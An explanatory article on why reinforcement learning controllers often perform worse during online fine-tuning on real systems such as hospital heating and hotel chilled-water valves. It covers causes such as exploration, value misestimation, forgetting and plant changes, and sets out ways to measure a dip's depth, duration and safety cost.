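# Performance dips during reinforcement learning on real vehicles and production systems: the safety risks and how to weigh them

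## What a performance dip is

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts, receives a numerical reward for the result, and adjusts itself to collect more reward in future. When it learns on a real machine, the controller often gets worse before it gets better, and this period of worse performance is called a performance dip. A dip in a simulator wastes computing time, but a dip on a real system can injure people on the road, or ruin product and damage equipment in a factory.

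*Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation* (Wang, White and White, 2025) uses the hypothetical example of a hospital's heating and cooling system. The existing controller probably wastes energy, but it keeps the building at a reasonable temperature. A learning controller could perhaps reduce the waste, but it must not make patients and staff uncomfortable while it learns. The example is useful because performance is already acceptable at the start, so learning could make it worse.

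The basic terms of the field fit the hospital well enough. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, by which the controller picks an action in each situation: given the outdoor temperature, the readings from the wards and the hour, open this valve to 40%. The *return* is the total reward that a policy collects over a run, and it is the standard measure of performance. Most algorithms give later rewards less weight, so that the return is

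G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Valves*, describe a learning controller for the chilled-water valves of hotels that makes a decision every five minutes, with γ set to 0.98. A reward four hours off then counts for about 38% as much as an immediate one.

The *value function* is the learner's estimate, built from experience, of the return that will follow a situation or an action. The policy shifts towards actions with a high estimated value, so errors in the estimate lead to errors in the policy, which is how many dips begin. *Exploration* means trying actions other than the one that currently looks best, to learn about them. To find out whether the wards stay warm with less heating at four in the morning, the controller has to turn the heating down at that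 hour, and on some nights the wards will not stay warm.

A hospital also has logs, perhaps years of them, from its existing control system. *Offline pretraining* means training a policy on such recorded data without controlling the building. *Online learning* means updating the policy from data it collects while it controls the real system. Online learning that follows pretraining is usually called fine-tuning. The *baseline policy* is whatever controlled the building before online learning started. A *performance dip* is a period of online learning in which performance is below that of the baseline policy.

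Whether performance has dipped depends on the baseline. Wang and colleagues compare the learner with its own pretrained policy, as most researchers do. A hospital manager would compare it with the old control system. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers both comparisons, because a pretrained policy does not always beat the behaviour recorded in its training data. If the pretrained policy is slightly worse than the old control system, performance could stay at or above its starting point throughout fine-tuning. The researcher's graph would then show no dip, even though the wards were colder than before. A safety assessment therefore has to compare the learner with whatever ran the plant before.

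Dips are common in experiments. Wang and colleagues started from near-optimal policies on simulated walking and running robots and tested several fine-tuning methods, including three designed to offer some protection against a drop. Performance dropped with every method in at least one of the two environments. In a further test, with an unprotected method in three environments, the better starting policies fell further in one, and in the other two all the policies fell to near-random performance before eventually recovering. This is a concern for the hospital, whose existing control is decent. More cautious algorithms in the same study largely avoided the drop but learned slowly.

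### Unlearning and forgetting

In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) distinguish two kinds of performance drop at the start of online fine-tuning. *Unlearning* is a drop from which the policy may recover. *Forgetting* destroys what the policy learned in pretraining, so recovery becomes nearly impossible.

Their demonstration uses a simulated robot arm doing a series of kitchen chores. They pretrained it on recorded data with three established algorithms, CQL, IQL and Cal-QL, then stopped using that data and let each policy keep learning from new experience alone. Performance dropped immediately with all three. With CQL and IQL, the success rate fell to nearly zero and did not recover over the rest of the run, which is forgetting. Cal-QL recovered but struggled to exceed its starting level. The missing data explains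 much of this, because the same algorithms worked as intended when the researchers kept mixing the old recordings into the training. An operator who does the same can probably expect a milder dip.

While performance is falling, unlearning and forgetting look the same, so an engineer watching the return on the second day cannot tell whether it will recover. Zhou and colleagues therefore also measured how far the fine-tuned policy had moved from the pretrained one in the situations it was encountering. Their own method dipped and recovered quickly, and its policy had changed only slightly in those situations, much less than the policies trained with CQL and Cal-QL. A brief dip is therefore weak evidence that the earlier learning is gone.

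They also doubt that any algorithm can avoid the dip in every task. In some tasks a tiny change of action turns success into failure, so any update to the policy risks a sudden drop in performance. Freezing the policy for the first 10,000 or 30,000 steps, while the value function adjusted to the new data, only delayed the dip until the policy started to change. Their impossibility argument concerns learning without the old data, across all possible tasks. It does not show that performance must dip when the task is heating a hospital, which is presumably an easier case because room temperature responds smoothly to a valve.

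*The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes *stability*, the ability to preserve earlier performance, from *plasticity*, the capacity to improve further. A policy whose performance collapses and then rises above its earlier level has plenty of plasticity but little stability, and its final score would show only the plasticity.

Forgetting is permanent only for the network in training. An operator who saved the earlier policy can restore it, a step known as *rollback*, but this doesn't repair a pipe that burst or recover a batch that spoiled in the meantime.

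### Harm during learning

Much research on reinforcement learning judges a method by the policy it ends up with. This is sensible in a simulator, where failures during training hurt nobody. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019) point out in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* that real systems do not have separate environments for training and evaluation. Exploratory actions "do not come for free", and the controller has to perform reasonably well and act safely throughout learning. They mention methods that violate safety constraints during training but produce a trained policy that respects them. Such a method succeeds on a benchmark, but in the hospital its violations during training would leave people in cold wards.

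The same problem arises during preparation, because researchers choose the settings of most learning algorithms by running the whole training many times and keeping the settings that worked best. Wang and colleagues write that for the hospital this would mean running the trials "while patients and doctors are in the building".

Some recent work reports the early phase separately. *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on stable fine-tuning, reports both the drop from the initial success rate to the lowest point in the first 100,000 online steps and the average success rate over the last 50,000 of 400,000 steps. A method can do well on the second measure and badly on the first. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that dips early but has strong final performance. All 24 runs in its analysis recovered, half of them within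 about 12,000 steps and the slowest within 38,000. The paper still advises safeguards for real use, such as keeping the pretrained policy as a fallback or limiting aggressive updates at first.

A *recovery time*, the time until performance is back at the baseline level, means little to an operator until it is converted from steps into hours. The robot arm that Zhou and colleagues used for a physical test makes ten decisions a second, so 12,000 steps take 20 minutes. At one decision every five minutes, as in the hotels, they take six weeks. A heating controller that decides once an hour would need about sixteen months. Step counts from simulated robots are not reliable forecasts for buildings, though, since other algorithms on other problems may need far fewer steps.

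*Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) describes the nearest real counterpart to the hospital, an occupied family home in Indiana where a learning controller set the thermostat for a month in the winter of 2025. The researchers had pretrained the controller to imitate the existing control. It then updated itself every two hours on the first day and every night after that. At the start it gave almost no weight to keeping the target temperature, and the house became quite cold. The occupants first complained on day two, when the controller was already recalibrating towards comfort. The researchers estimated that the whole adaptation took one or two days. The controller always took the action that was best according to its current estimates, with no deliberate exploration, but those estimates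 were inaccurate.

It caused nothing worse than discomfort, partly because the researchers had added a rule, outside the learner's control, that blocked any thermostat setting below 17 °C. This rule is a very simple *safety filter*, software that checks each proposed action and replaces it if it could lead to a forbidden state. The occupants were also presumably healthy enough to tolerate a cold evening, which a hospital cannot assume of its patients.

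### Two things that resemble a dip

A policy may finish training worse than the baseline and stay there, in which case waiting for recovery is a mistake. The reward can also be wrong, so that the controller steadily improves at something nobody wanted.

Ali and colleagues give an example of a wrong reward. If the reward rises whenever a cooling valve uses less energy than its target, the controller can earn reward by keeping the valve shut, even as the rooms become very uncomfortable. They removed that bonus from their design for this reason. With the bonus, the return would rise as the rooms got hotter. This would not be a dip under the earlier definition, because performance as measured by the reward would be improving. More training ends a dip, but it would make this problem worse.

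So operators need to watch more than the return. A *safety cost* is a count of harmful or near-harmful events, kept separate from the reward, and it can rise even as the return rises. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues recommend counting violations of each safety constraint separately and tracking those counts during both training and operation.

In practice the categories overlap, as the Indiana house shows. Over the month the controller saved about 21% of the heat pump's energy compared with a constant setting, but it kept the house at 18.3 °C on average, against 19.9 °C under the old control. Under a standard comfort formula, 13.5% of people would be dissatisfied, up from 7.3%. When Mulayim and colleagues corrected for the lower indoor temperature, the saving shrank to 8%, which suggests that much of it came from keeping the house colder. Two more complaints arrived in mid-February, well after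 the first adaptation. Both times the house was at 18 °C, exactly the temperature the occupants had asked for at that time of day.

A dip probably didn't cause those two complaints, because the controller was hitting its target, but the target did not match what the people in the house found comfortable. The cause of the low average is less clear. The researchers had set the reward's penalty for discomfort by hand, and a higher penalty might have kept the house warmer. They also think a longer run might have improved comfort, because most of the controller's parameters were still changing when the month ended. One month in one house is too little data to tell how much of the discomfort came from a long dip and how much from the reward.

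### Which systems can have one

Most learned controllers in buildings cannot have a performance dip because they do not learn while operating. According to Ali and colleagues, such controllers are rarely used outside simulation, and engineers typically train the deployed ones offline and freeze them at deployment. Of the five earlier systems in their comparison, two were never used in a building, two ran with frozen policies (one with periodic updates), and one learned online in a laboratory setting. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of the field, explains that researchers usually train in simulation first because exploration in an occupied building is costly. It cites an earlier review in which only 11% of the studies involved a real building.

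A frozen policy cannot get worse by learning, but it may still perform badly. The simulator may have been wrong, or the pumps may wear until the policy no longer suits them. Such wear is one argument for letting systems keep learning.

A dip requires a policy that changes while it is in control of a system. The Indiana controller is a clear example, with updates every night on the live system. A dip can also happen across a series of fixed policies. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues describe a cycle in which engineers train a first policy on the old controller's logs, run it, train a second policy on the data it produces, and repeat. Each policy stays fixed while it runs, but the process still learns on the real system in large steps, and any new release may be worse than the one before. They therefore want evidence that a new policy improves on the old one before it takes over. If testing between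 releases is thin, engineers may discover that a policy is worse only once it is running the plant.

The hotel controller combines the two. Every night it runs up to 10,000 updates on recorded data. A separate program scores the resulting policy on data from Sundays held back from training, and a policy that passes automatically replaces the old one. For now the controller runs only in shadow mode, on 104 units, logging what it would have done while the existing system controls the valves. A dip at this stage would appear only as a run of poor decisions in the log. Ali and colleagues say their tests on recorded data can show that the controller is fit to take over, but only a live trial can show that it does better than the system it replaces. A bad update could affect guests from the first night of that trial.

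## Why performance falls when learning starts

A learning controller can get worse for several reasons that look much alike on a graph of the return. Wang and colleagues sort the explanations in the research literature into three groups: the network loses what it learned in pretraining, the new data differ from the recorded data, or the value function overestimates some actions. An engineer in charge of a real plant needs finer categories, because a faulty value function and a worn pump require different responses, even though either could leave the wards cold for a week.

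Several of the causes depend on how a value function learns. After each action the learner computes a target,

target = reward + γ × (estimated value of the next situation)

and moves its old estimate part of the way towards it. The *learning rate* sets how far: at 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the distance. Because the target itself contains an estimate, an error about one situation spreads to the situations that lead to it.

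### Exploratory actions

Exploration lowers performance even if the learner's estimates are perfect. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Time-Varying Systems* (Hamadanian, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2022) describes an exploration phase in which a controller tries both good and bad actions. The controller performs poorly during this phase and becomes useful only afterward.

The performance lost to random choices is easy to calculate for a single decision. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a widely used online algorithm, trains toward a policy that picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(q/τ), where q is the action's estimated value and τ sets how random the choices are. Suppose one valve setting has a value of 10 and another has a value of 8. With τ at 1, the controller picks the worse setting about 12% of the time and loses an average of 0.24 per decision. Lowering τ to 0.5 reduces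 these figures to about 2% and 0.04.

The total harm from exploration also depends on what happens afterwards. Wang and colleagues point out that an exploratory action early in a run can lead to situations that the pretrained policy handles badly for the rest of the run, while one near the end has little time to do damage. A hospital's heating runs continuously, so it has no late stage at which exploration becomes less harmful.

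If exploration causes the dip, poor results closely follow the random actions, and performance recovers when an engineer turns exploration off without changing the policy. If performance stays low, the policy itself has got worse. This seems to have happened in Wang and colleagues' experiments. They held SAC's τ at 0.01, which should make its choices much less random, but the dip was no milder. The Indiana house also went cold under a controller that did no deliberate exploration.

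### Overestimated values for unseen situations

Recordings of a competent controller leave out many situations. A hospital's logs contain hardly any nights when somebody shut off a ward's heating, so pretraining does little to correct whatever value the network happens to give such a night. Cautious pretraining algorithms lower these value estimates, but Wang and colleagues note that this works only for situations in the data. In other situations, an estimate can be far too high.

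The paper illustrates the consequences with a diagram that has no numbers, so the values here are only illustrative. Suppose the good action in the current situation is worth 10. Another action leads to a state that never occurred in the training data. The network estimates this state's value at 15, but its true value is 2. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9 and the learning rate 0.1, and assume the estimated value of the action leading to this state stays at 0.9 times the state's estimated value.

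The controller takes the good action until exploration sends it to the unseen state. It receives a reward of 2 there, and the state's value drops by a tenth of the error, from 15 to 13.7. The action leading there now has a value of 0.9 × 13.7 = 12.33. This is more than 10, so the controller returns to that state.

| Visit | Value of the action leading to the state | Value of the state before the visit | Value of the state after the visit |
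|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (exploratory) | below 10 | 15.00 | 13.70 |
| 2 | 12.33 | 13.70 | 12.53 |
| 3 | 11.28 | 12.53 | 11.48 |
| 4 | 10.33 | 11.48 | 10.53 |

After the fourth visit the action's value is 9.48, and the controller returns to the good action. Each visit was actually worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 instead of 10, a loss of 8.2. The total loss over four visits is 4 × 8.2 = 32.8. Exploration accounts for a quarter of this, and the overestimate accounts for the rest. At a learning rate of 0.01, correcting the same error would take 36 visits, and the total loss would be about 295.

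The example assumes a table with a separate entry for each state. A neural network computes every value from the same weights, so similar states tend to share errors. If the network overvalues one kind of night without heating, it probably overvalues dozens of slightly different ones too. Sharing weights can help, because correcting one state's value may also lower the values of similar states. But training on similar states that are still overvalued can also raise the corrected value again. Suppose this adds 1 to the state's value between visits. The value then settles at 12, where each visit removes the 1 that the other updates add. Since 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 is more than 10, the controller does not return to the good action while this continues.

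An engineer who has kept a copy of the original value function can use it to check for overestimation. Wang and colleagues let SAC fine-tune for 10,000 steps, after which its performance had generally fallen. They then used the original value function to compare SAC's new actions with those of the pretrained policy in 1,000 situations from the recorded data. SAC had shifted towards actions that had higher values under the original function but that the pretrained policy did not favour, presumably because the recordings contained little evidence for them. InAC, a more cautious algorithm, mostly had not shifted in this way. If a controller shows this shift and its returns are well below the predicted values, overestimation is the likely cause.

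### Underestimated values that spread

Pretraining can also leave values too low. CQL, one of the algorithms in the kitchen experiment, deliberately lowers the value of actions that the recordings do not support. It adds a penalty to the usual training error:

penalty = α × (average value of the policy's actions − average value of the recorded actions)

where α sets the strength. This is sensible while the policy cannot test anything, because it favours actions with known results. It can cause trouble once online learning begins, through a process that Zhou and colleagues call a "downward spiral":

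1. The pretrained policy takes control and soon reaches situations slightly outside the recordings.
2. To update the value of its last action, the learner needs an estimate for what comes next, and pretraining has pushed that estimate too low.
3. The target is therefore too low, and the learner marks down an action that may have been perfectly good.
4. The reduced value enters the targets for earlier actions and lowers them in turn.
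5. If the learner still uses a pessimistic algorithm, the penalty keeps lowering the values of untried actions, with little new data to counter it.
6. The policy changes to fit the distorted values. By the time the values recover, it has lost its earlier skill.

The error can carry back through many earlier steps. Suppose a controller earns 1 at every step and γ is 0.9. The true value is then 10 everywhere, because 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. If pretraining has left the estimate for the next situation at 4, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, and the target one step earlier is 1 + 0.9 × 4.6 = 5.14. The error shrinks by a tenth with each step back. With the hotels' γ of 0.98 it shrinks by only a fiftieth, so about half of it remains 34 decisions earlier, which is nearly three hours at one decision every five minutes.

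The downward spiral could explain the kitchen experiment, in which CQL and IQL fell to nearly 0% success without the recorded data and did not recover. This explanation fits CQL best, since IQL has no such penalty, but IQL's estimated values also fell at the start of online learning. Zhou and colleagues also varied the share of recorded data in each training batch for Cal-QL, from 25% down to none. With less recorded data, the estimated values strayed further and performance fell more. Cal-QL adjusts the scale of its values during pretraining to prevent such a drop, but this was evidently not enough without the recorded data. *ANCHOR* reports a similar comparison for CQL on four tasks. Removing the recorded data often caused a sharp early drop. The main exception was a door-opening task in which the policy was poor to begin with.

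Attempts to prevent overestimation can also make performance fall. Wang and colleagues used the lowest estimate from a group of networks. With ten networks, performance on two of three simulated robots dropped quickly and had not returned to its initial level after 700,000 steps, and the estimated values were much too low. With two networks, performance also fell severely but improved faster and ended higher. On the third robot, a larger group helped. Fine-tuning generally went better when the estimates were close to the true return, so lower estimates are not always safer.

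Comparing predicted values with the discounted return that the controller later collects is therefore a useful check. Predictions far above the return suggest overestimation. Predictions that plunge when online learning starts, while returns are still normal, suggest the downward spiral. This comparison is better for diagnosis than for warning, because *ANCHOR* found that measures based on the value function did not reliably predict an early collapse. In the same paper, performance collapsed even with an added penalty that slowed the change in values.

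### New data overwriting old skills

Training on this week's data can also change how the controller behaves in conditions that did not occur this week, because both depend on the same network weights. If a hospital starts online learning in April, the network may train on mild nights for months and lose its ability to handle hard frost, and nobody would notice until winter.

*The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* treats the switch from recorded to live data as a continual learning problem, in which a system must learn new things without losing old ones. The task stays the same, but the mix of situations in the data changes, which can be enough to cause forgetting.

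The error on incoming data may not reveal a problem. In the kitchen experiment, the error on recorded data grew substantially as Zhou and colleagues retained less of it, but the error on incoming data stayed small regardless. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* also links failed fine-tuning to an exploding error on the old data. An engineer should therefore keep a fixed set of old recordings and test the network on it regularly.

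Some of this loss is harmless. In one group of simulated tasks, a robot had recordings from nearly all of a maze but only one goal to reach during online learning. Zhou and colleagues' method changed its behaviour considerably in the recorded situations but still recovered quickly, because many of those situations had nothing to do with the goal. A hospital can tolerate less of this loss, since frost will return. The old skill may also matter most in the rarest situations, such as a pump failure or a power cut, so the test set should include more of them than their frequency would suggest.

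### Updates too large for the data behind them

Online learning begins with very little new data, and a few lucky results can make a bad action look good. Suppose the established action is worth 10 and an alternative is worth 8, but single trials of the alternative vary with a standard deviation of 6. After four trials, the average has a standard error of 3. If the results are normally distributed, the alternative has about a one-in-four chance of averaging above 10. With ten equally poor alternatives, the chance that at least one looks better is about 95%, so a learner that switches completely to the best-looking action would almost certainly perform worse. After 100 trials of an alternative, its chance of looking better is less than one in 2,000.

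A large change also moves the policy away from the situations in which its value function is reliable. *ANCHOR* includes a proof that, near the pretrained policy, the average error in the values can change by at most an amount proportional to the square root of the new policy's distance from the pretrained one. Even a small move can therefore matter, because reducing the distance to a quarter only halves this limit. The proof assumes that a small change in the policy leads to a small change in the situations it visits. This is plausible for a system that controls room temperature but less so for a robot that either inserts a peg or misses the hole.

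In the paper's experiments, performance collapsed on all three tasks when nothing kept the policy near its starting point. Changing the batch size, learning rate or network size did not consistently prevent the collapse.

Abrupt changes from one saved policy to the next are a sign of this cause when they occur in situations with little new data. An engineer can also copy the network several times and repeat the update on each copy with a different random sample of the same data. If the resulting policies choose different actions in the same situation, the data did not justify so large a change.

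### A system that changes

Sometimes performance falls even though the learning was sound, because the system no longer behaves as it did when the controller learned. Hamadanian and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulated service that forwards requests to several servers, where one job in ten takes ten times as long as it should. The controller decides how long to wait before sending a duplicate of a slow request to another server. A waiting time that helps under one workload can cause congestion under another.

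A pretrained controller performed badly on a workload very different from those it was trained on. A controller that learned online had to explore again at each new workload, and delays got worse before they improved. It also forgot earlier workloads and had to relearn them when they returned. So when a system changes, exploration and forgetting can make performance dip again, long after the first dip has ended.

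This evidence comes from computing, but the same reasoning should apply to physical plants. A cutting tool wears gradually, a new batch of feedstock can alter a process overnight, and the weather can change slowly or suddenly. In each case, the same action in what looks like the same situation then has a different result, so the old value estimates are wrong.

Detecting the change automatically is difficult. Hamadanian and colleagues show request rates from a real web service that shifted smoothly, abruptly or without clear pattern. General-purpose detection methods performed poorly under realistic conditions, but detectors did better when the researchers built in knowledge of the particular system. A machine shop, for example, might record the hours on each tool, and a chemical plant the composition of each delivery. Constantly exploring a small amount led to poor policies and was hard to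 tune.

The clearest sign that the plant has changed is that a frozen policy gets worse too. An engineer can check this by putting the old controller back for a shift, if that is safe. If it performs worse than it used to, the plant has probably changed, and rollback will not restore the earlier performance. If it performs as well as before, the learning is more likely at fault.

### Whether a dip is avoidable

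Zhou and colleagues doubt that a learner without its old data can avoid an initial drop in performance in every task. One reason is that the policy meets situations that differ from its training and has to change before it has learned much about them. They cite earlier theoretical work for the general claim and offer an intuition about tasks with abrupt rewards, but they give no proof of their own.

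Tests in six simulated environments suggest that inaccurate values are not the whole problem. Freezing the policy at first, so that the values could be corrected before it changed, only delayed the dip. A likely reason is that a frozen policy collects data mainly about its own actions. Its value estimates for those actions may be excellent by the end of the freeze, but the policy then moves to other actions, whose values remain largely untested. *ANCHOR* also tried initial periods of various lengths in which the pretrained policy only collected data, and none reliably prevented a collapse.

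de Lara and Shkurti (2026), in *SMAC*, give a different explanation. They tested whether a lack of recorded data was to blame, using recordings from a policy that succeeded 70% of the time in two environments. Even when they had made the dataset large enough for pretraining to find an optimal policy, online fine-tuning quickly destroyed what the network had learned. More thorough logging may therefore do little by itself to prevent a dip.

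They attribute the drop to the shape of a landscape in which each point is one setting of the network's weights and the height is the return. Pretraining reaches the top of one hill, but online learning eventually finds policies on another, and a learner that moves in small steps has to cross the valley between them. They looked for such valleys by measuring the return along a straight line between the weights before and after fine-tuning. Performance dropped at the start of fine-tuning in tasks with a valley on this line, but not in tasks where the return rose steadily along it. This evidence is only suggestive because, as they acknowledge, training need not follow a straight line.

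Wang and colleagues had found something similar when they blended a near-optimal pretrained policy with the final policy that SAC reached from it. A 70/30 blend performed little better than random, and performance approached the optimum only when the final policy's share passed about 80%. They think it is natural to assume small drops but consider the ones they observed excessive. Their cautious algorithms largely avoided the drop but learned slowly, which suggests that much of the dispute is about speed, since the hard part is improving quickly without a dip.

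De Lara and Shkurti provide the best evidence that a dip is avoidable. Their pretraining method starts the policy at a point from which it can reach the later optimum without first getting worse. With SAC as the online algorithm, they report no drop in any of six simulated tasks, whereas policies pretrained with IQL dropped in four of the six. Their method also avoided a drop in all six tasks with a second online algorithm, but in only four with a third.

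This does not refute Zhou and colleagues, because half of every online training batch was recorded data, and the learner also began with 5,000 steps collected by the pretrained policy. A smooth start is also judged by average performance, generally over five runs per task, whereas a hospital gets only one run, which could be a bad one. The hospital also cannot check for a valley beforehand, because the measurement requires the weights from the end of fine-tuning.

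## How to measure a dip

Suppose that on a typical winter day, the hospital's old heating control gets a return of 100 and one ward spends an hour below 18 °C. A learning controller then takes over for eight days of similar weather. It runs its pretrained policy on day 1 and updates it every night after that. These figures are illustrative.

| Day | Return | Shortfall below 100 | Ward-hours below 18 °C |
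|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 85 | 15 | 3 |
| 3 | 60 | 40 | 11 |
| 4 | 70 | 30 | 8 |
| 5 | 90 | 10 | 2 |
| 6 | 101 | 0 | 4 |
| 7 | 106 | 0 | 5 |
| 8 | 108 | 0 | 5 |

The *relative depth* gives the size of the fall:

relative depth = (worst return − baseline return) / baseline return

Day 3 was the worst, so the relative depth is (60 − 100)/100, or −40%. Wang and colleagues use this formula with the pretrained policy as the baseline, and estimate its return by running it without updates.

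Recovery time measures how long the dip lasts, which relative depth leaves out. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* defines it as the first checkpoint after the fall at which performance is back at its starting level. A checkpoint is a moment when the researchers score the policy. The hospital recovers on day 6 when measured against the old control.

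The *accumulated loss* combines depth and duration:

accumulated loss = sum over all days of max(0, baseline return − return that day)

The accumulated loss here is 97, or nearly one full day of the old control's return. Days above the baseline count as zero, so later gains cannot cancel the loss. Wang and colleagues compare some of their settings by the area under the learning curve over the first 500,000 steps, a related total in which late gains do offset early losses. Offsetting is reasonable for an energy bill, but warmth on day 8 does not make up for a patient being cold on day 3. Accumulated loss also does not distinguish a short, deep dip from a long, shallow one. Two days at 60 and sixteen days at 95 both come to 80, though patients might not even notice the second.

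The last column shows the safety cost, which totals 39 ward-hours, compared with the 8 that the old control would have caused. The return is above the baseline from day 6, so an operator who watched only the return would have declared the dip over that day. But the wards are cold for 14 ward-hours over days 6 to 8, instead of the usual 3. The safety cost therefore needs its own baseline and recovery time, and by that standard the hospital has still not recovered on day 8.

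### Separating the loss from the gain

*The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* expresses stability and plasticity as separate terms of one equation, called degradation and online improvement:

best performance = prior level + degradation + online improvement

The prior level is the return of the pretrained policy or the average return in the recorded data, whichever is higher. Degradation is the worst performance during fine-tuning minus the prior level, and it is never above zero. Online improvement is the best performance minus the worst. For the hospital, the recorded data come from the old control, so the prior level is 100 and the equation is 108 = 100 − 40 + 48.

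Suppose the pretrained policy at a second hospital starts at 90 and climbs to 108 during fine-tuning without ever falling. The equation becomes 108 = 100 − 10 + 18. The degradation is still negative because the pretrained policy was worse than the old control from the start.

The equation holds for every possible run because the prior level and the worst performance cancel out. It therefore predicts nothing, but it helps distinguish runs that end equally well. Some methods reset the network to random weights before online learning, which would make the hospital's equation something like 108 = 100 − 100 + 108. In the paper's experiments, resetting improved later performance in 13 of 23 settings where the pretrained policy was much worse than the recorded data. Someone who compares methods only by their best performance could therefore choose one that begins by discarding the existing controller.

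The terms also don't reflect the order of events, so an operator still needs the plot of performance over time. If a controller starts at 108 and collapses to 0 on the last day, its "online improvement" is 108, although its performance only got worse.

### Measured depths and recovery times

Wang and colleagues conclude from 15 runs per setting that the loss tends to be more severe when the starting policy is near-optimal. In two of the three environments where they varied the starting policy, this result is largely arithmetic. If every policy falls to the level of random actions, the best one loses the most, whether or not it is more fragile.

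*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* reports 24 recovery times, from three runs on each of eight simulated tasks. The median was 12,000 steps and the maximum was 38,000. Eighteen of the runs recovered within 20,000 steps.

Recovery time differed greatly between the two types of robot. It took 6,000 to 18,000 steps with HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, and 10,000 to 38,000 with Hopper, which has one leg. Six of the 12 Hopper runs needed more than 20,000 steps. On four of the tasks, the researchers had changed the gravity, friction and reward after pretraining, but this hardly affected the median recovery times.

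All 24 runs ended in recovery, but the sample is small. If the runs were independent trials of one process, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 12%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

The paper also compares the size of the drop between methods. On the four unchanged tasks, the average drop was 7.9 for its own method and 3.4 for Cal-QL, but their average final scores were 95 and 43. Cal-QL's score probably had less room to fall, because two of the four tasks used recordings of random behaviour, from which it had learned little. A small drop is weak evidence in a method's favour if its policy was poor to begin with.

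These drops are hard to interpret because the comparison gives no unit. In one of the changed Hopper tasks, the drop is 20.4 and the lowest score averages 27.7. If the drop is in points, the policy started at about 48 and lost 42% of its score. If it is a percentage, the policy started at about 35 and lost 20%.

A much longer dip appears in Su, Luo and Zhang's *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (2025). They fine-tuned Hopper policies with IQL, using two ways of preparing the recorded data and ten runs for each. Under their original budgets of 450,000 and 400,000 steps, the average score went from 108.4 to 102.5 with one and from 121.0 to 120.1 with the other. Anyone who saw only these figures would conclude that fine-tuning had almost no effect.

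When the Hopper runs were extended to a million steps, performance dropped drastically at the beginning, recovered later and finally rose above its starting level. The scores at 400,000 and 450,000 steps came from late in the recovery. Exactly when the recovery was complete is unclear, because the remaining gaps are smaller than the standard errors. In the other study, a robot of the same type recovered within 38,000 steps, with a different algorithm and different data. Recovery time depends on the whole set-up, so a figure from one set-up can't be assumed to hold for another just because the machine is the same.

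### From steps to hours

To convert a recovery time, multiply the number of steps by the time between decisions.

| Steps | Ten decisions a second | One every five minutes | One an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 20 minutes | 6 weeks | 16 months |
| 20,000 | 33 minutes | 10 weeks | 2.3 years |
| 38,000 | 63 minutes | 19 weeks | 4.3 years |
| 400,000 | 11 hours | 3.8 years | 46 years |

These step counts come from simulated robots, so the table only illustrates how to convert steps into time. A real heating controller would have to recover in far less than 46 years to be useful.

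Even for a fast machine, the conversion from steps to time may be too optimistic, because training has to keep pace with the machine's decisions. In the experiments behind the first three rows, 100,000 online steps took about 8.5 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly three steps a second. At that rate, 12,000 steps take about an hour, compared with 20 minutes at ten steps a second. A real robot making ten decisions a second would have to slow down, learn less from each step or use faster hardware. The computing time hardly matters for a heating controller.

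Measurement can also start too late. Before fine-tuning, the same method gives each of up to 100 pretrained policies a trial of up to 500 steps on the new task and keeps the best five. Those trials could add up to 50,000 steps, more than the slowest recovery, and the paper states that its online budget excludes them. In a hospital, up to 100 untested policies would each control the heating before the official start of learning. In the paper's tests, a version that ranks the policies from recorded data alone has only slightly lower final scores. Su and colleagues count their trial runs as part of the budget, which is the better practice for assessing a real system because a cold room affects patients whether or not learning has officially started.

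### Averages that conceal the worst run

Most published learning curves show an average over several runs, which can hide dips that happen at different times in different runs. For example, ten hospitals might each try a learning controller for ten days. Each hospital has a return of 100 on nine days and 20 on one, and the bad day falls on a different date at each hospital. The average across hospitals is then 92 on every date, so the published curve would be a flat line 8% below the baseline of 100, although every hospital had a dip of 80%.

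Taking the worst return in each run before averaging across runs avoids this problem. Wang and colleagues do this when they compare the overall stability of different methods. The measure is useful because it shows that SAC fell much further during training than a more gradual method of their own, although the two ended with similar gains.

An average of worst returns can still hide the worst run. In one HalfCheetah task from the recovery study, the lowest score averages 39.3 over three runs, with a spread of 21.2. If that spread is a standard deviation, at least one run must have fallen to about 27 or lower. The 95% confidence bands around the learning curves of Wang and colleagues can also hide a bad run. They show the uncertainty in the average, so they narrow as the number of runs grows, even if one run in 15 is a disaster. A useful report would list the depth and recovery time of every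 run. It would include runs that never recovered, recorded as "more than 700,000 steps" or whatever the limit was, because leaving them out makes the typical recovery look faster.

Averaging over time also makes a dip look milder than it is. The mean return over the hospital's eight days is 90, which looks like a dip of only 10%. The averaging period should be no longer than the plant can tolerate bad performance, and a ward in January can tolerate it for only a few hours.

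### Noise that looks like a dip or a recovery

Short periods have the opposite problem, because single scores are noisy and the lowest of many noisy scores is usually well below the true average. Suppose a controller's true average daily return stays at 100, and its return varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 5. If the variation follows a normal distribution, the worst of 10 days will be about 92 on average, the worst of 100 days about 87 and the worst of 500 days about 85. The measured relative depth grows from −8% to −15% as the number of days increases, even though the true average never dips.

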